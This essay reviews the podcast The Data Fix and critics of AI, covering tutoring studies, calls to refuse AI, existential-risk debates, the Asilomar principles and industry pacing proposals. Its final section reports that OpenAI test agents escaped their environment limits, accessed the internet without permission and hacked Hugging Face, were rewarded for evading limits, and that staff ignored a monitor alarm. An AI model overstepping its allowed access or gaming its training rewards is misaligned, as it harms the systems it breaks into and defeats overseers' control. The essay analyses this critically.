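As Guest would expect, students with the plain chatbot looked better while they had it but did worse once it was gone. The hints prevented this decline, but students who got them did not do measurably better on the exam, despite their huge improvement in practice.

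Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues did find a gain in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025). They had 194 Harvard physics students study one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around problem-solving and discussion, with the two formats swapped for half the students. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and most students spent less time on the lesson. The result is more impressive because the comparison was with good teaching. But the instructors had carefully designed the tutor and supplied it with worked solutions, and they tested students right after each lesson, so the study didn't measure how much students remembered in the long term.

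Both experiments fit Guest's three categories better than they fit a general verdict against chatbots. Neither shows what years of daily use do to a person. They are still better evidence than the headline claim, in one article Hogan links to, that people who entrust tasks to AI are losing critical thinking skills. Unless researchers assign people to use AI or go without it, they can't easily tell whether AI weakened people's thinking or people who already disliked mental effort used AI more.

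Most of the moral case for refusal would hold with either result. An AI tutor that doubled what students learn would still depend on the same books and labor. But refusing such a tutor would mean that some students learn less than they could have. The demand for a ban on AI in assignments depends more on the evidence, and the *Open Letter* treats harm to learning as its most serious concern. Times Higher Education's *Invoking AI's harm to critical thinking is a weak defence for universities* accepts that struggling unaided with a text is worth preserving, but objects to talk of "self-lobotomisation". A simpler defense for universities is that an assignment is supposed to show what the student can do, and an essay by a chatbot doesn't show that, even if using the chatbot doesn't harm the student's thinking.

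### Decomputing

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in critical AI at Goldsmiths, University of London, wants the refusal of AI to extend far beyond universities. By January 2025 he was proposing "decomputing", his term, as an alternative to the British government's plan for growth through AI, in *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025). He discussed it with Hogan in April 2026. The episode notes link to his preprint, *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), where he describes decomputing as a tactic that draws on degrowth, the idea that rich economies should deliberately use less energy and material; "deautomatisation", or undoing automation; and conviviality, the philosopher Ivan Illich's term for technology that leaves people free to shape their own lives.

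In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan objects to scale in particular because AI needs enormous amounts of data, computing and energy, and because it most easily takes over institutions that have already centralized their decisions. His example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, which tried to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. Its staff had a language model sort contracts into those to keep and those listed for cancellation as "munchable". The tool was ready on the second day. McQuillan thinks this was possible because anyone who controlled the central systems could bypass the experienced people who knew what the contracts were for.

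He wants people to respond by forming councils from union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups. A council would ask how any new technology affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things. It could then refuse the technology or demand a different one. His example of what might come after refusal is the workers who occupied the GKN factory in Italy, which made truck axles, and turned to cargo bikes and solar panels.

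McQuillan says these councils "collectivize the refusal of AI", which decides the outcome before anyone has asked the questions. A democratic council would have to be free to approve an AI tool that passed its questioning. He also regards appeals to existing authorities as fruitless, but campaigners in Uruguay succeeded when they challenged Google's plans in court.

In a March 2026 talk, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, McQuillan asked why investors keep funding a technology that is "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims". That premise is now as outdated as the Radboud researchers' claim about academic work. His objection to concentrated power does not depend on it being true, because AI that works well gives more power to whoever controls it.

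### Who owns the recordings

In a March 2025 episode, the rhetoric scholar Collin Bjork helped separate the objections to AI by comparing two speech-to-text tools. Otter.ai is a commercial service, while Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own software for the Māori language. Hogan contrasts the "capitalist logics" behind Otter with Te Hiku's principles of stewardship, community and collaboration.

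Karen Hao described how Te Hiku collected its recordings in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). About 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku kept control of the recordings so that outside companies couldn't use them without benefiting Māori. Otter and Te Hiku both train software on recorded voices, so anyone who rejects Otter but welcomes Te Hiku is objecting more to how the recordings are owned and exploited than to the technique.

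Community ownership would address much of Hogan's complaint about stolen material and exploitation. It would not address deskilling, because students could still use a community-owned chatbot to write their essays. Te Hiku's approach is also hard to reconcile with Guest and colleagues' demand for open-source technology, because Te Hiku protects its speakers partly by restricting access. Refusers therefore need to decide which objection matters most to them before they can say what kind of AI they would accept.

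### People who use it anyway

Four weeks after the episode with Guest, Hogan released her conversation with the anonymous interviewee who regularly hands work tasks to a chatbot. In the notes, Hogan asks whether there is any shame in doing this, why people would pretend not to, and whether it is bad for the brain. She leaves the questions open. Shame may discourage some people from using AI, but it also gives users a reason to hide their use, which violates the honesty principle.

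Artists on the show have had other reasons not to refuse AI completely. Tobias Williams and Hogan talked in 2023 about the conflicted feelings of "resisting with the tools of creation" while making and teaching art. Steph Maj Swanson discussed Loab, an unsettling figure Swanson could have found only by using an image generator. Loab appeared in AI images after Swanson experimented with negative prompts, which tell the generator what to avoid.

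The September 2026 episode with Jill Fellows turns to private life and discusses chatbot companions. Hogan writes that people may become attached to chatbots more because they easily convince themselves than because the technology is sophisticated. That would explain why ELIZA, a simple program, moved its users in the 1960s. But she also mentions the "programmed sycophancy" of today's chatbots, and companies that design their products to flatter people help convince them.

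The readings for the episode include the philosopher Shannon Vallor on "moral deskilling", the worry that people lose moral skills when technology takes away their chances to practice them. This resembles Guest's calculator problem, except that the skill at risk is caring for someone rather than addition. Another reading, *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, is Michael Geoffrey Asia's account of secretly writing a chatbot's replies. One worker's story can't show how often this happens, but people who confide in a companion app have little way of finding out whether a person is replying.

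## AI risk, hype and safety

People who refuse chatbots may disagree about what AI can do. Some of Hogan's guests think it does far less than its makers claim, while others worry that nobody will be able to control it. The gravest fear is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Since 2023, guests on *The Data Fix* have disagreed about whether that fear is reasonable and who gains when people share it.

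### What the guests fear

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a guest in 2023, used to be a longtermist and now regards talk of existential risk as part of a harmful ideology. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of the case for it rests on arithmetic. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom took 10¹⁶ as a low estimate of how many people could still live on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives. Torres objects that numbers this large can make almost any suffering today look trivial.

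Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group longtermism with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them expect technology to transform humanity, and Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics. In *Enough, with Adam Becker*, Hogan (2026) calls the ideas that influence tech billionaires "mostly eugenics-based pseudoscience and bad readings of sci-fi". Becker, a science writer, criticizes the billionaires' plans for space and superintelligent AI in his book *More Everything Forever*. Alina Utrata discussed the space plans on the show in June 2024. According to Hogan's notes, Utrata thinks that people who imagine outer space as "empty" are already treating it as territory.

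The writer Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a 2024 essay, that the label lumps together people who disagree, particularly about AI. Some want to build superintelligence quickly, and others want to stop anyone from building it. Even if these people shared a history in eugenics, that would not show whether AI is dangerous. People also don't need to consider Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people to worry about AI, because a small chance that it will kill everyone now alive would be reason enough. Torres's argument is therefore much stronger against longtermism than against the fear of AI.

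Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna attack AI's reputation instead. Hogan (2025), in *Con, with Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna*, writes that AI companies are turning to areas such as health and education "to try to recover their costs". If AI is a con, warnings that it might destroy the world are a kind of advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful.

Hagen Blix, who wrote *Why We Fear AI* with Ingeborg Glimmer, thinks that debunking the hype is not enough because the fear of AI reflects real class interests. In the notes to Blix's March 2025 episode, Hogan attributes this fear among people who are not billionaire CEOs to the threat of deskilling, in which employers need less skill from their workers and can pay them less. For example, a translation agency might have its translators correct a machine's drafts at a lower rate instead of translating. This can happen even if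 the machine translates worse than they do, so proving that it makes mistakes won't protect their wages.

Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp thinks the danger is real and blames the industry for it. In a 2023 essay, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, he questioned the assumption that researchers will eventually find a way to control AI that is more capable than people. In *Safety, with Remmelt Ellen*, Hogan (2024) introduces him as someone "really grappling with the ethics, hype, and harms of the industry". His example shows that people can worry about both present harms and extinction.

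### Blue and Hogan on Asilomar

Hogan gave her own views on AI safety at length in *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a paper she wrote with Gwendolyn Blue of the University of Calgary. Blue and Hogan argue that the people behind a well-known set of AI principles borrowed a method from biologists and repeated its faults.

In 1972 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects gut bacteria. Scientists call such combined material recombinant DNA. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked researchers to suspend this work until they understood the hazards better, which led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975, 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how the research could resume.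 They recommended physical and biological barriers to keep new organisms contained. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

Berg thought Asilomar succeeded because experts discussed plausible risks they could do something about. Its critics, including Blue and Hogan, reply that the experts also decided which questions mattered, which kept the public from discussing what the research was for. Many of the original organizers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000 and agreed that the model no longer worked, partly because genetics had become a business.

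In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held an invitation-only AI conference at the same place. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary principles for developing AI. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training more powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The biologists had stopped work before they met to write rules, the reverse of the institute's order.

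Blue and Hogan criticize this process, saying it promoted longtermism, gave the public little chance to take part and strengthened the industry's control over how governments regulate AI.

Blue and Hogan argue that longtermist stories about utopia and doom draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance, racism and environmental damage. The principles are poor evidence for this, since only five of the 23 are listed under longer-term issues, while others cover subjects such as privacy, responsibility and sharing AI's economic benefits. They fairly criticize several of these as vague, but even a vague principle about privacy addresses a present harm.

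Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less concerned about its immediate harms. The experiments measured the concerns of ordinary readers, so talk of existential risk could still lead legislators or funders to spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem.

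The charge about participation is the strongest. The institute chose who attended, and the public saw the principles only once they were finished. Blue and Hogan name critics, including Gebru and Bender, who were missing from the conference and from the lists of signatories.

To show industry control, Blue and Hogan contrast the publicly funded scientists of 1975 with the wealthy people and technology institutions behind the AI principles. They quote Berg's warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". The contrast is somewhat overstated, because Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of the recombinant DNA technique, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Blue and Hogan also present the pause letter as leaving labs in charge, although it called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, for new regulators, and for liability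 when AI causes harm. Still, they had good reason to rate the chances of a real pause "slim to none", since Elon Musk signed the letter and started an AI company the same year.

The paper has several factual errors:

- **Effective altruism:** Blue and Hogan credit the concept to Bostrom and define it as a belief in creating wealth for the public good. The movement grew out of groups founded by Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others, and asks how people can do the most good with their time and money. Earning a lot in order to give it away is only one of its strategies. Bostrom's main influence was on thinking about existential risk.
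- **Attendance:** they give the 2017 conference over 1,000 participants, but it had a little over 100. They may have confused attendance with signatures, since more than 1,000 AI researchers signed the principles.
- **Dates:** they put the pause letter five years after the principles, when it was six.

The attendance error weakens their own case, since a smaller meeting would have been even more exclusive. Their mistake about effective altruism is more serious because it makes the movement look like a defense of wealth from the beginning, which is part of what they are trying to prove.

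They end by asking for AI's profits to go to the public and for regulators to have more power to halt harmful uses. These changes would go further than inviting a wider range of people to the next conference. Their call to give regulators this power is closer to the pause letter than they acknowledge.

### Has the industry oversold AI?

In April 2025 Hogan and two colleagues wrote the preface to a collection of short speculative essays, published in June 2026. In *Predictions*, Hogan, Laser and Ongweso (2026) accuse tech giants of investing billions in AI prediction systems while "overselling their actual capabilities". They mainly mean software that forecasts things like consumer behavior and market trends, but in the introduction they extend the criticism to chatbots, which they say "produce nothing but probability-based predictions of word sequences".

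By the end of 2026, AI had proved results that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades without success. In November, Dan Kagan-Kans reported that an AI from OpenAI had produced a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. It showed that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December, the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* described how Anthropic's model Claude had settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a generalization of ordinary space) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not.

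Describing these systems as "nothing but" text predictors is therefore wrong. A language model does produce text by predicting it piece by piece, but how it produces text is a poor guide to what the text can accomplish. People who called AI a con because they thought it could not do serious intellectual work were mistaken.

The preface's criticism of forecasting is stronger. Success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI can predict whether a particular person will commit a crime or miss a loan payment. A computer can check a proof line by line and reject it if a step fails, so a model can make many mistakes on the way to a correct result, but nobody can check a prediction about a person's future in advance.

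The proofs raise some of the critics' other concerns. The outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on. This resembles Hogan's complaint that companies build AI from stolen material, and it matters more when the AI succeeds. Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett, guests in May 2024, have warned that scientists using AI may produce more while understanding less, and a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why.

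Months before these proofs appeared, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) wanted critics to stop relying on AI's failures. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, he points out that systems that don't work "would pose no threat to labor". He worries about AI agents, which write and run code to carry out tasks, because their errors can build up unnoticed until, say, a government wrongly denies a retiree's benefits.

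His title adapts "stochastic parrots", the name that Bender, Gebru and two colleagues gave language models in 2021 for reproducing likely patterns of text. He meant the essay partly as a defense of that work, but Bender disliked its first sentence, "AI technology is advancing". *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, recounts the dispute. She asks which systems he means and how he is measuring the advance. He answers that he meant language models, especially their move into writing code, and that he was thinking of improvements in the user's experience. The mathematical proofs now provide a much better measure of the advance.

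Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal (a contributor to *Predictions*) argue that critics' methods are part of the problem. Their 2024 paper, *The Method of Critical AI Studies*, says that scholars read too much into individual outputs, rely on theories about older kinds of computing and assume that algorithms cause harm in a simple, direct way. The introduction to *Predictions* has a similar weakness. Hogan and colleagues note that people who build predictive models often adjust parameters at the expense of explanation, and say that this causes chatbots' hallucinations, or confident falsehoods. A better explanation is that training teaches a model to produce plausible text, which may not be true.

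Lee Vinsel, a past guest, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. Hogan and her co-editors recognize this danger and admit that academics do it too, sometimes to win grants. In May 2025, Dani Shanley and Gemma Milne talked with Hogan about how critical scholars might need a more nuanced relationship to hype. But a critic can avoid criti-hype and still underestimate AI. Critics can avoid both mistakes by testing what a system can do before deciding what its success or failure would mean.

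### Who gains from the warnings?

Events in 2026 also test the claim that talk of AI risk serves the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

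Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to the Axios report *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

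Sacks has a point about some of the plan. A large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a small one can, and Amodei opposes a general pause, which would hurt Anthropic more. But the waiting period would fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to offer the government a veto over its training. The plan puts almost no burden on Anthropic until it becomes law, so the better test is whether the company still supports these provisions when a legislature is about to pass them.

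The Center for AI Safety is harder to fit into the claim, because it has also attacked one of the industry's leading companies. Blue and Hogan cite its 2023 statement on extinction, which OpenAI's Sam Altman signed, as an example of rhetoric that distracts from present harms. But on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the center organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

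The statement also supports Blue and Hogan's doubts about voluntary promises. Its organizers criticized Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. A company can withdraw such a commitment whenever keeping it becomes expensive, so both groups have reason to prefer laws.

### Rogue AI or poor oversight?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many news outlets said the models "went rogue", as in Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Hogan discussed this with Salvaggio in the August episode "Rogue". In her notes, she contrasts AI "going rogue" with "sloppy oversight" and writes that people can disbelieve the companies' doom marketing and "still be a bit worried". The episode falls between Bender and Hanna's dismissal of the technology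 and Ellen's alarm.

Salvaggio explains his side in *The System From Nowhere*, a Cybernetic Forests newsletter essay linked in the notes. He objects that the word "rogue" hides the people who made the decisions. OpenAI trained a model to be good at cybersecurity, removed the safeguards that would have blocked it from hacking and tested it on a machine with a live network connection. He does not think the company staged the incident for publicity, but he thinks talk of rogue models covers up bad security. He also rejects the idea that developers are losing control to an emerging intelligence, since they choose to build and train it.

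OpenAI's technical report, published the day before Hogan and Salvaggio recorded the episode, supports much of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission about two months before the disclosure. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

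But the report also describes behavior that nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to get around the limits of their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards after doing so, which can make a model more likely to do it again. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. These similar cases make it less likely that one company's lapse is the whole explanation, though Salvaggio could reply that the whole industry is careless, and he does blame its culture of speed.

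"Rogue AI" and "poor oversight" are therefore compatible explanations. The agents broke the limits OpenAI had set, and OpenAI's training and supervision contributed to this. Many AI safety researchers would agree with Salvaggio that the cause lies in how people train models. They worry because developers can reward the wrong behavior without noticing, so an action can result from human decisions even if nobody chose it or knows how to prevent it.

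The distinction still matters for fixing the problem. If the staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they might have prevented the break-in, but the models would have kept the behaviour they had learned. To change that behaviour, OpenAI would have to find and correct the training rewards that produced it. Until then, it relies on someone noticing alarms and acting on them to stay safe.
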